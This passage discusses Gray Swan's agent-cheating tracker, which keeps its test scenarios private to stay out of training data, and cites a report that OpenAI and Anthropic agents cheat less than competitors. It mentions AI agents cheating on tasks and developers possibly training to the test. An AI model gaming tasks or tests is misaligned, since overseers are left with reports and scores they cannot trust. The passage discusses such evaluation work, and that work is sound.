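Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. It pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will make companies compete on safety as well as capability. If they do, the cheating rate will become a target, and developers could lower it by training on scenarios that resemble Gray Swan's, whether or not their agents cheat less elsewhere.
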